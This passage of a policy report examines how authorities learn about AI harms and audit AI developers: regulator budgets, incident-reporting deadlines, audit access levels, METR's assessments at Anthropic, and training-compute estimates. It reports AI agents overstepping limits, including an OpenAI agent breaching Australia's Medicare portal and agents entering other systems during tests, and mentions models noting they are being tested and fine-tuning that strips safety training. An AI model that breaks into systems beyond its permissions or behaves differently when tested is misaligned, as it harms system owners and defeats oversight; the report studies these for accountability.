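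Supervisors also have a good reason to go slowly. They may have to defend a decision in court, so they can't easily rely on a tool whose reasoning nobody can reconstruct. This caution explains some of the gap, but the old computer systems and lack of skills that supervisors also mention are harder to justify. The data-collection figures are the better guide to oversight of the two kinds of measure, because they concern what an authority knows about the firms it supervises.

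### Three British regulators

Evidence from other fields includes fewer surveys and more testimony. In February 2026, three British regulators testified to Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, whose members come from both Houses. The transcript is published as *Human rights and the regulation of AI* (2026). Britain has at least 13 regulators whose remits touch on AI, according to Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told*, and none that deals only with AI.

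The Equality and Human Rights Commission, which enforces the law against discrimination, had a budget of £17.1 million in 2012, then the minimum it needed to carry out its legal duties. The budget has stayed there since, apart from a small rise expected for the following financial year. Mary-Ann Stephenson, who chairs the Commission, put the loss at 35 per cent over ten years. The Commission took on new duties over that time, such as work on reporting the gender pay gap. The government had promised to consult regulators about the capacity they would need for AI before it set its spending plans, but Stephenson said that nobody had consulted the Commission.

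Stephenson also said that when AI discriminates, the Commission's difficulty is "less about powers" than about capacity. It can demand the data behind a system that seems to produce unfair results, but it can't investigate very many such systems. One system that needs scrutiny is the software that searches for faces in Britain's national police database. A Home Office report in November 2025 found that the software wrongly matched black women in up to 9.9 per cent of cases.

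In the transcript, the complaint about money came mainly from the equality regulator, although Computer Weekly reported that all three regulators saw resources, and not powers, as the constraint. Andrew Breeze of Ofcom, which regulates communications and online safety, said that keeping up with AI was a challenge but that Ofcom had the resources to meet it. Ofcom employed about 100 technology experts and about 60 specialists in AI and machine learning. William Malcolm of the Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law, said the office could always do more with more money but worked within what it had. The equality regulator had a budget of £17.1 million, and employing as many AI specialists as Ofcom would take up a large part of it.

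Even Ofcom has few AI specialists for the number of services it oversees. Breeze estimated that about 150,000 services fall under the Online Safety Act, which requires websites and apps to protect users from illegal content. That is 2,500 services for each specialist. Many of those services are small and may use little AI, so the ratio exaggerates the problem, but Ofcom still has too few specialists to inspect services regularly. It has to rely on companies to assess their own risks and then choose which services to examine.

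Breeze also said that some AI chatbots and image generators are not clearly covered by the Online Safety Act, and that Ofcom has no powers over the companies that develop the underlying models unless they also run a service it regulates. Ofcom talks to AISI instead. None of the three regulators can stop a company from releasing an AI product.

The Joint Committee on Human Rights put more weight on these gaps than on budgets when it finished its inquiry in September 2026. Its *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* called for a single AI regulator and said existing regulators cannot test AI systems before release or block those with unacceptable risks. The data protection regulator was less worried. It had told the committee that AI's challenges to privacy were complex but not "insurmountable under the current legislation", according to Mondaq's *Joint Committee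 On Human Rights Publishes Report On The Regulation Of AI*.

The committee and Stephenson were mostly discussing different tasks. The equality regulator has the powers to investigate a system that is already rejecting job applicants, but it needs more staff. Stopping a dangerous model before release would require a new law, however many staff were added. The government had until 14 November to reply, according to *AI & Human Rights* (Ludlam, Beard and O'Connor, 2026). Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights* records that the deadline passed without any commitments.

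### Medical devices

Regulators of physical products are better placed to see AI in use, because many of them must approve a product before anyone can sell it. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews most medical devices of any significant risk before sale, including software that reads scans. It therefore has a list of AI products, which had more than 1,200 entries by mid-2025. Few other regulators could produce a similar list.

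Manufacturers must also tell the FDA within 30 days when a device may have contributed to a death or serious injury, or within five working days if the public needs urgent protection. The FDA says it receives more than two million reports a year on devices of all kinds. Its staff can't investigate each one, so they have to look for patterns.

AI makes patterns of faults harder to find. A nurse notices when a pump breaks, but when software overlooks a tumour, the doctor sees a scan marked as normal. The patient may learn of the mistake a year later in another hospital, and no one may ever connect it to the earlier scan and file a report. A long list of approved products and a legal duty to report help regulators, but they work best for faults that people can see.

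### How authorities learn of harm

Authorities hear about harm from companies that must report it, people who complain, employees who speak up, and companies that volunteer the information. The newest AI laws rely heavily on compulsory reports.

Under the EU's AI Act, providers of high-risk systems must report serious incidents to the authorities in the country where they happened. An incident is serious if it leads to death or serious harm to health, serious damage to property or the environment, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of fundamental rights. Providers generally have 15 days to report after learning of an incident, but only 10 if someone has died and two if critical infrastructure has been disrupted. Because the Act's high-risk rules have been delayed, national authorities are unlikely to receive many of these reports before December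 2027.

The duty on general-purpose models already applies. Providers of the most capable ones must tell the AI Office about serious incidents "without undue delay". The Act sets them no deadline in days, but the voluntary code of practice uses the same limits of two, 10 and 15 days and adds a five-day limit for serious cybersecurity breaches involving a model.

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026 and covers the most capable models, gives developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police. The law defines these incidents narrowly, with examples including injury or death caused by loss of control over a model, and a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring in a way that makes a catastrophe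 more likely. The largest developers must also send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use in-house, which is one of the few ways for any authority to learn about such models.

All these deadlines start when the company finds out about an incident, so a company that rarely checks its logs can meet them and still report an incident months after it occurred. Legislators could address this by requiring companies to monitor their systems as well as report on them.

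Complaints come from people who have been harmed, and can reveal faults that a company has overlooked or ignored. The AI Act lets anyone complain to a national authority if they think a company has broken its rules, and companies that build products on someone else's general-purpose model can complain to the AI Office. But a person has to know that AI was involved and where to complain. Stephenson told Parliament about an Uber Eats driver who couldn't log on to work because facial recognition software failed to recognise him. The only remedy he could find was a court case, which he could not have afforded without the equality regulator's help. Many other drivers probably give up before getting that far.

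A complaint can also uncover a fault in the data rather than the model. Stephenson mentioned that the British tax authority tried to find people who were claiming child benefit after leaving the country. In 63 per cent of the cases, the person had not left for good. The travel data left out, for instance, the return of people who flew out but came home over the Irish land border. A test of the software alone might well have missed this gap.

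Employees can report things that outsiders cannot see, such as a decision to release a model despite a failed test. SB 53 forbids developers from punishing safety staff who report a serious danger to the public, and it requires the largest developers to set up an anonymous internal reporting channel. The AI Office opened an online tool for anonymous reports in November 2025, and since August 2026 EU law has protected people from retaliation for reporting breaches of the AI Act. That protection may do little for the many employees of leading developers who work in the United States. Whistleblowers also cannot report problems that nobody inside the company has noticed.

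The remaining source is the companies themselves, which have disclosed a good deal. In September 2026 Google acknowledged that its Gemini model had entered three companies' systems without permission during safety tests in May, according to Mynavi News' *OpenAIのAIエージェント、オーストラリア政府の医療統計ポータルに不正アクセス* (2026). Meta disclosed a similar incident. The companies deserve some credit for coming forward, but they chose when to do so, and Google waited about four months after the event.

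### The breach of Australia's Medicare portal

One case from 2026 shows how long it can take for news of an incident to reach authorities. In June, during an internal test at OpenAI, one of the company's agents was looking for figures on medical spending and got into a website with statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The agent was an internal version without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government released to parliament in November.

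The damage was slight. The agent reached some non-public files, but the defence minister, Richard Marles, told reporters that the portal holds national totals and no patients' medical histories or bank details. *Albanese calls OpenAI agent's Medicare breach 'unacceptable'* (Jose and Thomas, 2026) describes the breach as possibly the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website. The dates below come from that article, Information Age and Mynavi News.

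| Date in 2026 (Australian time) | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the Medicare portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the breach by this date | 54 |
| 1 September | OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, meets Marles and does not mention it | 74 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 83 |
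| 11 September | The agency's cybersecurity staff see the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm that the portal has a weakness | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learn of the breach | 92 |
| 24 September | The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announces it | 97 |

OpenAI recorded the breach 54 days after it happened, and the prime minister's office learned of it after 92 days. The company found it only when it searched billions of past test and training runs for misbehaviour. Services Australia had not noticed the agent inside its own system, and the government has ordered an investigation into why.

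OpenAI then took another 29 days to tell anyone in Australia. It said it spent the time "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long' to reveal agents*. This delay is the hardest part to excuse, because although a company needs some time to check what happened, OpenAI could have sent a short warning first and the details later. Altman met the deputy prime minister during these weeks, when OpenAI's security team knew about the breach, but this doesn't establish that Altman knew.

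The government was responsible for the last nine days of the delay. OpenAI had written to a mailbox meant for members of the public who spot security flaws. Services Australia's staff checked it once a day, so they first saw the email about 36 hours after it arrived. They spent the following days confirming the problem, but the people responsible for AI and cybersecurity across the government heard nothing until 19 September. Albanese called OpenAI's way of giving notice unacceptable. A government can reduce this sort of delay cheaply by giving AI companies one address for serious incidents and having someone on duty to read what arrives.

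It is less clear that a reporting law would have helped. With a 15-day deadline from 12 August, the government would have heard by 27 August, two weeks earlier than it did. Under the five-day limit in the EU's code of practice, it would have heard by 17 August. But under the European and Californian rules, companies report to authorities there, which would have had to pass the news on. California's law probably wouldn't have applied anyway, because nobody was hurt and the agent does not seem to have been trying to escape OpenAI's monitoring.

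The Australian government plans dedicated AI safety legislation for 2027, and its task force on the breach is considering whether current law is adequate and whether anyone committed a crime. Maurice Chiodo, a mathematician at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, told Jose and Thomas that policymakers should first consider enforcing existing laws against breaking into computers. Prosecutors could enforce those laws without waiting for parliament, but only in cases they hear about. The first 54 days would have been shorter only if OpenAI had checked its agents' logs sooner or Services Australia had noticed an intruder on its website, and no reporting deadline would have changed that.

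## What access do auditors need, and what do they get?

What examiners can find out depends on their audit access, meaning which of a company's models, documents, logs and staff they may use. OpenAI's records contained evidence of the Medicare breach for weeks before anyone outside the company heard about it. An examiner with an ordinary ChatGPT account could not have found that evidence by asking questions, because the agent responsible was an internal version.

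In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) argue that auditors usually get too little access. They call access "black-box" when an auditor sees only a model's outputs and "white-box" when the auditor can also study and alter its inner workings. "Outside-the-box" access is information about how the company built and uses the model. When they wrote, publicly known outside audits of the leading commercial models had relied almost entirely on black-box access.

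### What each level of access can establish

With black-box access, an examiner writes prompts and studies the answers. A single harmful answer proves that the model can fail. A run of good answers proves much less, because nobody can try every prompt. Suppose an examiner tries n prompts, drawn at random from real use, and sees no failures. The highest failure rate p that still fits this result, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level, comes from

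(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

If a model answers 3,000 randomly chosen prompts without failing, auditors can rule out a failure rate above one in 1,000. But a model that answers 100 million prompts a day could pass this test and still fail almost 100,000 times a day. Attackers also don't choose their prompts at random, and a developer that knows the test can train the model to pass it without fixing the underlying flaw.

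*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box testing as the minimum for any informative audit. Such testing gives evidence about the actual system, works on any kind of model and carries less risk than deeper access. Google went further in 2021, while lobbying the EU over the draft AI Act, and claimed that there would always be better ways to check a system than reading its source code. Casper and colleagues call that claim unsubstantiated. Both papers support letting auditors query the model, and they differ mainly over how often that is enough.

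When a chatbot refuses to help with a pathogen, an outside user can't tell whether the refusal comes from the model or from a filter around it. With the filters off, an examiner can find out what the model would do for someone who got past them or stole the weights. The model may still refuse because it learned to in training, which can hide an ability. Testing without filters also doesn't show how dangerous the public product is, so the examiner needs to test it with the filters on as well.

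Companies often hide the full text of a model's reasoning from users. An examiner who reads it may find a statement in the reasoning that the model is probably being tested. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a Californian nonprofit that tests advanced AI. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let its examiners read the raw reasoning of their most capable internal models. An incriminating passage is good evidence of a problem, but a model's written reasoning is not a reliable record of how it reached its answer, so the absence of such passages is only weak evidence of safety.

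Auditors can find a model's failures faster when they have access to its internals, meaning its weights and the signals that pass through it. With this access, software can calculate how a small change in the prompt would alter the output, and work towards a failure instead of guessing. Researchers have used this method on open models to find prompts that also caused failures in GPT-4 and Claude 2, whose internals they could not inspect.

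Access to a model's internals can also provide evidence that a fault is absent, which queries rarely do. Casper and colleagues give the example of an auditor who suspects that a model flatters users' political views. With queries alone, the auditor can only collect answers and judge whether they look biased. An auditor with access to the internals can check whether any of the model's internal signals distinguish conservative users from liberal ones. If none do, the model is very unlikely to be tailoring its answers to users' politics. Such methods were still imperfect in 2024, and nobody could fully explain a large model.

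Fine-tuning means training a finished model a little further. Fine-tuning a language model on a small number of harmful examples can undo most of its safety training, so an examiner who is allowed to fine-tune can bring out abilities that safety training normally suppresses. This kind of testing matters most for models that anyone can download, that customers can adjust, or that thieves might copy. If fine-tuning fails to bring out an ability, the model may still have it, because the examiner may have used poor settings. Developers can spend weeks or months finding good settings, so sharing their code saves examiners a lot of time.

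Company documents, logs and staff can help an examiner understand why a model behaves as it does. Examiners can use internal test results to decide where to look next and logs to see what the model did in real use, and staff can explain why the company released it despite a bad result. Auditing training data can also reveal problems. Outside researchers who audited widely used datasets found images of child abuse that earlier checks had missed. But a company can only hand over what it recorded, and employees may be mistaken or guarded. Examiners also can't check the records against the model unless they have access to it.

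### Security and trade secrets

Developers object that deeper access makes leaks more likely. Anyone who copied a model's weights could run it without safeguards, and a rival could save years of work. Casper and colleagues reply that an auditor can study a model without being able to copy it. The auditor can try out tests on a mock model, and the company can then run them on the real one without the weights leaving its servers. It can also bring auditors into a secure room at its offices. The International Atomic Energy Agency similarly sends more than 300 inspectors into nuclear facilities. Financial auditors work under confidentiality agreements and legal rules on conflicts of interest. Casper and colleagues add that a company's own employees may be a greater risk than auditors, because rivals constantly try to hire them.

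These replies address much of the concern about protecting the weights, but not all of it. The paper concedes that nobody had yet designed remote access that was both flexible enough for a rigorous audit and fully secure, since an auditor could reconstruct weights from some kinds of output. Auditors are also targets themselves. In *Update on Security at METR*, METR (2026) disclosed that attackers had stolen a key to public models in March and had probed its systems in May, trying and failing to reach internal data. METR believes they got nothing sensitive, but it called both incidents near-misses and increased its spending on security.

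Trade secrets are harder to protect, because sometimes an auditor's finding is itself a trade secret. How quickly a company's training methods are improving is evidence about risk, but it is also what a competitor would most like to know. A secure room can't protect that information, because the published report would reveal it. *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, a Reuters story from October 2026 carried by The Indian Express, reports that the laboratories also feared assessors would take know-how to rivals. One proposal was for company employees to watch the assessors at work, which would probably make staff less frank. Another would stop an assessor placed at one laboratory from working at a second at the same time, which would leave fewer people able to compare companies.

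### What the AI Office can demand

Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has had three powers over providers of general-purpose models. It can use them in sequence and doesn't need the provider's consent.

Under Article 91 of the AI Act, the Office can require documents and any other information it needs to check that a provider is meeting its duties. According to Mondaq, the Office must state the legal basis and purpose of each request, set a deadline and warn of the possible fines. This is outside-the-box access, and it takes relatively little effort from the Office because the company does most of the work.

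Article 92 lets the Office evaluate a model itself if the documents are not enough, or if its Scientific Panel has raised an alert about systemic risk. Before requesting access, the Office can hold a structured dialogue with the provider about its internal tests and safeguards. It can require access through an API, the interface that lets software query a model, or through other technical means, including source code. Christoph considers this access the most significant part of the power. But source code reveals fairly little about a trained model, because the model's behaviour depends mostly on its weights. To get white-box access, the Office would have to rely on the broader phrase "other technical means", and a provider might dispute its scope.

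If the Office finds a breach or a serious systemic risk, Article 93 lets it require the provider to comply, to reduce the risk, or in an extreme case to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The provider can also offer commitments during a dialogue, and the Commission can make these binding and close the matter, much as it does in competition cases.

Commentators disagree about the maximum fine for a provider that ignores a request or denies access. Christoph puts it at 1 per cent of turnover or €7.5 million, while Mondaq puts it at 3 per cent or €15 million. Article 101 supports the higher figures. It sets the same ceiling, 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for ignored requests, misleading answers, refused access and breaches of the Act's main duties. The lower figures match Article 99(5), which covers companies that mislead national authorities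 or the bodies that certify products. If the maximum fine were lower for refusing access than for a breach, a provider with something serious to hide could save money by refusing.

On 29 August, 27 days after gaining these powers, the Office sent its first formal requests. One set covered safety and security, independent outside evaluations, and how providers monitor their models after release. The Commission has not named the recipients, but Virkkunen reportedly confirmed that they included developers of some of the most advanced models. The other set went to more than 30 companies that had neither published the required summary of their training data nor joined informal talks with the Office. They had to supply the summary and explain how they comply with copyright law.

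For AI systems that it oversees directly, such as ChatGPT, the Office can also inspect premises and interview people. Mondaq describes no such power over general-purpose models. Officials could apparently question OpenAI's staff in person about ChatGPT but would have to write to the company about GPT-5. The Commission has since drafted procedural rules for cases about AI systems, covering time limits and companies' access to the case file. In November, the Future of Life Institute's *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on AI Office Enforcement Proceedings* broadly supported the draft but asked for stronger protection for outsiders who give the Commission information.

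### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The deepest publicly known outside examination of 2026 was voluntary. From 12 August to 29 October, METR studied how much Anthropic's use of AI was speeding up its work on new models. Faster development gives regulators less time to examine one model before the next arrives. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) appeared on 5 November.

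According to extracts reproduced in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Anthropic showed the assessors test scores for unreleased models, staff surveys, internal documents, and figures on training compute, algorithmic progress and spending on AI agents. The assessors also held about 15 interviews with key staff, on agreed topics that excluded the most sensitive ones. Anthropic refused to share a few relevant items. Two of its researchers met the assessors often and collected and analysed data for them, so company staff prepared some of the evidence.

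METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. An index of test scores put the speed-up at 1.9 times, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. About 80 per cent of the acceleration probably came from using AI, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), although that share is also very uncertain.

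An assessor with access only to public models would probably have underestimated the acceleration, and one with only staff opinions would probably have greatly overestimated it. Anthropic's published documentation for its Haiku 5.5 model had put the acceleration at 1.7, and METR's figure was higher because it included models that Anthropic had not released. In informal polls, employees estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster. METR treated this as very weak evidence, partly because one person working faster doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

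The assessors could also compare what Anthropic had told the public with what it had written privately. In August the company's public risk report described a large AI-driven speed-up in research that fell short of a doubling. The private version was less definite, as Brinsa (2026) recounts in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. In it, the company gave a central estimate of just under 2 and considered it plausible that the overall speed-up had passed 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the assessors agreed that the mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. The public wording may have been literally true, but it would have misled a regulator who relied on it.

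Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's report of about 100 pages. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could reveal that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's conclusions depended on them. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

Much of the evidence hidden by these cuts had several plausible interpretations, and outside readers can't judge whether they would have chosen the same one. METR also saw no major obstacle to further progress over the next 12 months, but its view of the possible obstacles changed several times as it received more detail, and the analysis behind its final view is missing. Readers also can't narrow the range from 1.3 to 3, which is wide enough to affect a regulator's plans. During a six-month examination, Anthropic would make as much progress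 as it used to make in about eight months if the true figure is 1.3, and in 18 months if it is 3.

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details are commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, which would worsen the risks METR worries about. This is a reasonable argument against publishing the evidence, but a much weaker one against showing it to a public body that can keep it confidential. Mowshowitz wants Congress to subpoena the full report. The AI Office could try to get it under Article 91, if it can show that it needs the report to judge whether Anthropic is meeting its duties on systemic risk.

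### Assessors inside the laboratories

While that assessment was under way, Anthropic began a separate, more permanent arrangement that gives a METR team access similar to an employee's. It announced the arrangement on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Six people have company computers, office space and roughly the same internal access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They do not have access to customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models.

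The case for auditors working inside a company is that much of the danger arises before release. In the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's agents hacked a platform where developers share AI models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught this because the problem arose much earlier in development. Some risks also depend on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every internal use of a model. Apollo would gain from a move to embedded evaluators because it is taking steps to become one. However, the Medicare breach also involved an internal version of a model, which supports Apollo's argument.

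Anthropic and the assessors argued most over publication. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in September that outside assessors should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI made a similar promise days later. But on 5 October both companies were still seeking strict control over what assessors published, according to people who spoke to Reuters. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking approval over the full text of reports. By 8 October Anthropic seemed to have softened its position with some assessors.

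Anthropic is now building three tiers of access for assessors. Those in the lowest tier investigate narrow questions and need permission to publish. Those in the middle tier see more and can publish without permission, subject to redactions they may challenge in public. METR is the only assessor in the top tier, with similar publication rights and far more access. The table compares four arrangements at Anthropic.

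| Assessor | What the assessor can use | Who controls publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR, review published on 20 October 2026 | The internal risk report only | Anthropic could veto or redact, but cut nothing |
| METR, August to October 2026 | Internal data and about 15 interviews | Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and removed most of the key evidence |
| METR, embedded team | Most of what Anthropic's risk assessors see | Anthropic has no veto and can require only narrow redactions, which METR may dispute |
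| SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit in the lowest tier | The chapter of the risk report on chemical and biological weapons | Anthropic must approve |

The formal terms of a review don't always predict how much the public gets to read. Anthropic had a veto over the October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), but never used it. Far more was removed from the assessment published in November, probably because the assessors had seen far more material worth hiding. For its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR had both the redacted and unredacted drafts of the company's report, which lets a reviewer notice if a redaction hides something important.

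OpenAI changed the structure, tone and emphasis of outside researchers' report on the Hugging Face incident and removed non-public data, according to РБК-Україна's *Контроль замість безпеки*. The researchers said their main conclusions remained. More than 200 researchers have signed an open letter asking for full independence, broad access and protection from retaliation by AI companies.

Anthropic compares its embedded assessors to the inspectors whom regulators station permanently in the largest banks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. The comparison fits the assessors' access but overstates their power, because AI laboratories choose their assessors, while a bank can't choose or remove its inspectors. In late September 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed a White House accord that promises independent evaluations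 but doesn't specify how to conduct them.

### The terms for AISI and CAISI

Government institutes also depend on companies' consent for access. OpenAI and Anthropic agreed in August 2024 to give CAISI, then called the US AI Safety Institute, access to major new models before and after release. In 2025 Anthropic let both CAISI and AISI test versions of its models without safeguards, and gave them internal documents on how the safeguards worked so the institutes could look for ways around them. This is deeper access than many regulators have, and companies may grant it more readily because neither institute can fine them.

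But an institute in this position can do little if a company narrows the scope of a test or delivers the model too late for a thorough one. Politics can also interfere, as it did when the White House asked companies to hold new models back from the British testers. The AI Office has a more secure right to demand access, but it still has to learn how to use that right. According to METR's website, METR gives the Office technical assistance and works with AISI, so public bodies may benefit from some of the skill METR's staff gain inside laboratories, even when the evidence can't be shared.

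### Testing takes compute

An examiner with full access can still get the wrong answer by stopping a test too early. Examiners usually cap the number of tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes) that an agent may use on a task. AISI raised the caps in 2026 and reported the results in *More compute, more capability*.

For about 8 per cent of AISI's narrow hacking tasks, agents succeeded only when they could use at least 10 million tokens, and some tasks took up to 50 million. No model completed a longer simulated attack, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, with a budget below 30 million. Raising the cap from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved results on software engineering tests by about 25 per cent. More compute made little difference on a set of health questions, where models reached their best scores within the usual budget. Extra compute seems to help most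 where an agent can check its own work, for example by running a program.

Low token caps understate the abilities of the newest models the most. AISI estimates the length of hacking task, measured by the time a skilled person would need, that a model can complete 80 per cent of the time. For the most capable models, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased this length from about two hours to about 14. The larger budget also made the trend among models released over the past year about 60 per cent steeper. AISI had earlier estimated, using the smaller budget, that task length doubled every 4.7 months. If the same correction applied to that estimate, the doubling time would fall to about three months.

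Testing costs more when a model is allowed more tokens per attempt. For a rough estimate, suppose tokens cost $2 per million and an examiner gives a model ten attempts at each of 78 hacking tasks, the number in AISI's analysis of how much compute such tasks need. With a cap of 2.5 million tokens per attempt, the full set costs at most $3,900. With a cap of 50 million, it costs at most $78,000, which a national institute can afford. But AISI expects tasks that would take a person a week to use billions of tokens. At one billion per attempt, 780 attempts would cost about $1.6 million for a single model, nearly a sixth of CAISI's annual budget.

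AISI is trying to predict the results of expensive tests from cheaper ones, and to find the smallest budget at which a model stops solving harder tasks. Examiners can also ask developers for free use of their models. METR takes no payment for its assessments but accepts access and tokens from the companies it examines, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. A public institute that did the same would save money, but the company could then limit how thorough the test was.

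## How is training compute measured, and how fast has it grown?

Anthropic voluntarily showed METR's assessors its figures for training compute. Most other outsiders have to estimate how many operations went into training a model, because the leading developers seldom publish the number and users can't work it out from the model's answers. The best-known estimates come from Epoch AI, an independent nonprofit research institute whose database covers more than 3,200 AI systems going back to 1950.

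### Counting from the model and its data

An estimate can start from the size of the model and the amount of text it learned from. The size is the number of parameters, which is another word for weights, and the text comes in tokens. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, a guide to the institute's methods, gives this formula for language models:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

If the developer goes through the same text twice, its tokens count twice.

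The 6 is the number of operations per parameter for each training token. The token first passes forward through the network, where each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, making 2 operations. The software then compares the model's prediction with the real next token and works backwards to find how to adjust each parameter. This backward pass takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass, because at every layer the software has to calculate how the error depends on both the layer's parameters and its inputs. It needs the result for the inputs to continue to the previous layer. The backward pass therefore adds 4 operations, for a total of 6.

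Meta published the figures for Llama 3.1 405B, a model it released in 2024, in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*. It has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

The formula is an approximation, and it works better for large models than for small ones. Epoch's guide includes a layer-by-layer count of the operations for the model in *Attention Is All You Need*, the 2017 paper that introduced the design behind most language models. The count gives 7.0 × 10^18 FLOP, while the formula gives 9.6 × 10^18. Most of the gap arises because nearly a third of that model's parameters are in tables that turn words into numbers, and the software looks these up without multiplying anything. In Llama 3.1 405B, the equivalent table holds less than 1 per cent of the parameters. The formula underestimates compute when a model trains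 on very long documents, because it leaves out the work of comparing each token with all the earlier ones.

### Counting from the chips

The other method ignores the model and looks at the machines:

training compute = chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that the training run achieves. It is always well below 100 per cent because chips spend time waiting for data from memory or from one another. Epoch puts the typical range for large runs at 30 to 50 per cent.

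Meta reported that Llama 3.1 405B took 30.84 million hours of chip time on Nvidia's H100, counting each chip separately, with utilisation between 38 and 43 per cent. An H100 can perform up to 9.89 × 10^14 operations a second on the 16-bit numbers Meta used. With utilisation at 40 per cent, the sum is

(30.84 × 10^6 hours) × (3,600 seconds) × (9.89 × 10^14) × 0.40 ≈ 4.4 × 10^25 FLOP

The second answer is 16 per cent higher than the first. Lost time probably explains much of the difference. Meta recorded 466 interruptions in one 54-day stretch of training, and chips waiting for a restart still count towards the total hours. If a tenth of the chip time was lost, the second answer falls to about 4.0 × 10^25, within 5 per cent of the first.

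Agreement this close depends on how much Meta disclosed. Someone who knew the chip hours but had to guess the utilisation from Epoch's usual range could have estimated anywhere from 3.3 to 5.5 × 10^25 FLOP. Epoch therefore prefers to count operations from the model and its data, but often can't. For ImageGPT, a 2020 image model, OpenAI disclosed roughly 2,500 chip-days and the type of chip, and Epoch had to assume the utilisation and the number format to reach an estimate of 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP.

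When a developer discloses neither the model's size nor its chips, Epoch may estimate training compute from test scores. It fits a curve relating compute to scores on each test, using models whose compute is known, and then estimates how much compute a model with a given score would have needed. For the leading language models of 2024, it restricted the comparison to models at least about as efficient as Meta's Llama 3 family. If a developer has since found much better training methods, the estimate will be too high because the resulting gains in scores will be attributed to extra compute.

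Epoch labels each record by how uncertain its compute estimate is. It expects 90% of "confident" estimates to be within a factor of 3 of the truth, 90% of "likely" ones within a factor of 10, and 90% of "speculative" ones within a factor of about 31. GPT-4's estimate is speculative because Epoch relied on secondhand reports of how long OpenAI trained it and on what. A speculative estimate of 10^26 FLOP has a range of about 3 × 10^24 to 3 × 10^27, which extends from below the EU's threshold of 10^25 to well above the largest documented training run.

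### Reinforcement learning, sparse models and number formats

Both methods suited the language models of 2020, which were trained almost entirely to predict text. In reinforcement learning, the model first generates attempts at a task, which takes about 2 operations per parameter for each token. Training on those attempts takes another 6, for a total of about 8, or fewer on average if the developer discards some attempts. An estimate based only on pretraining tokens will miss all of this computation, and developers rarely disclose how many tokens their models generated. An estimate based on chip hours can include it, but chips usually run less efficiently when generating text than when training, so an estimate that assumes 40 per cent utilisation throughout will be too high.

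A model's reported compute also depends on how its training is classified. Epoch's headline figure includes pretraining, but its database lists fine-tuning in a separate column, and Epoch decides what counts as fine-tuning partly from the developer's description. Two models trained with the same number of operations could therefore have different headline figures.

The later stages of training can greatly affect what a model can do. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic and its chief science officer, gave the company's figures for pretraining loss in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts text before any reinforcement learning. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost identical losses, but their scores on Anthropic's version of an Epoch index that combines many tests rose from 130 to 133 and then 140, according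 to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report. A measure of compute that covered only pretraining would have missed whatever raised the scores. The increase doesn't prove that the later training used a lot of compute, since better-designed training tasks could have the same effect.

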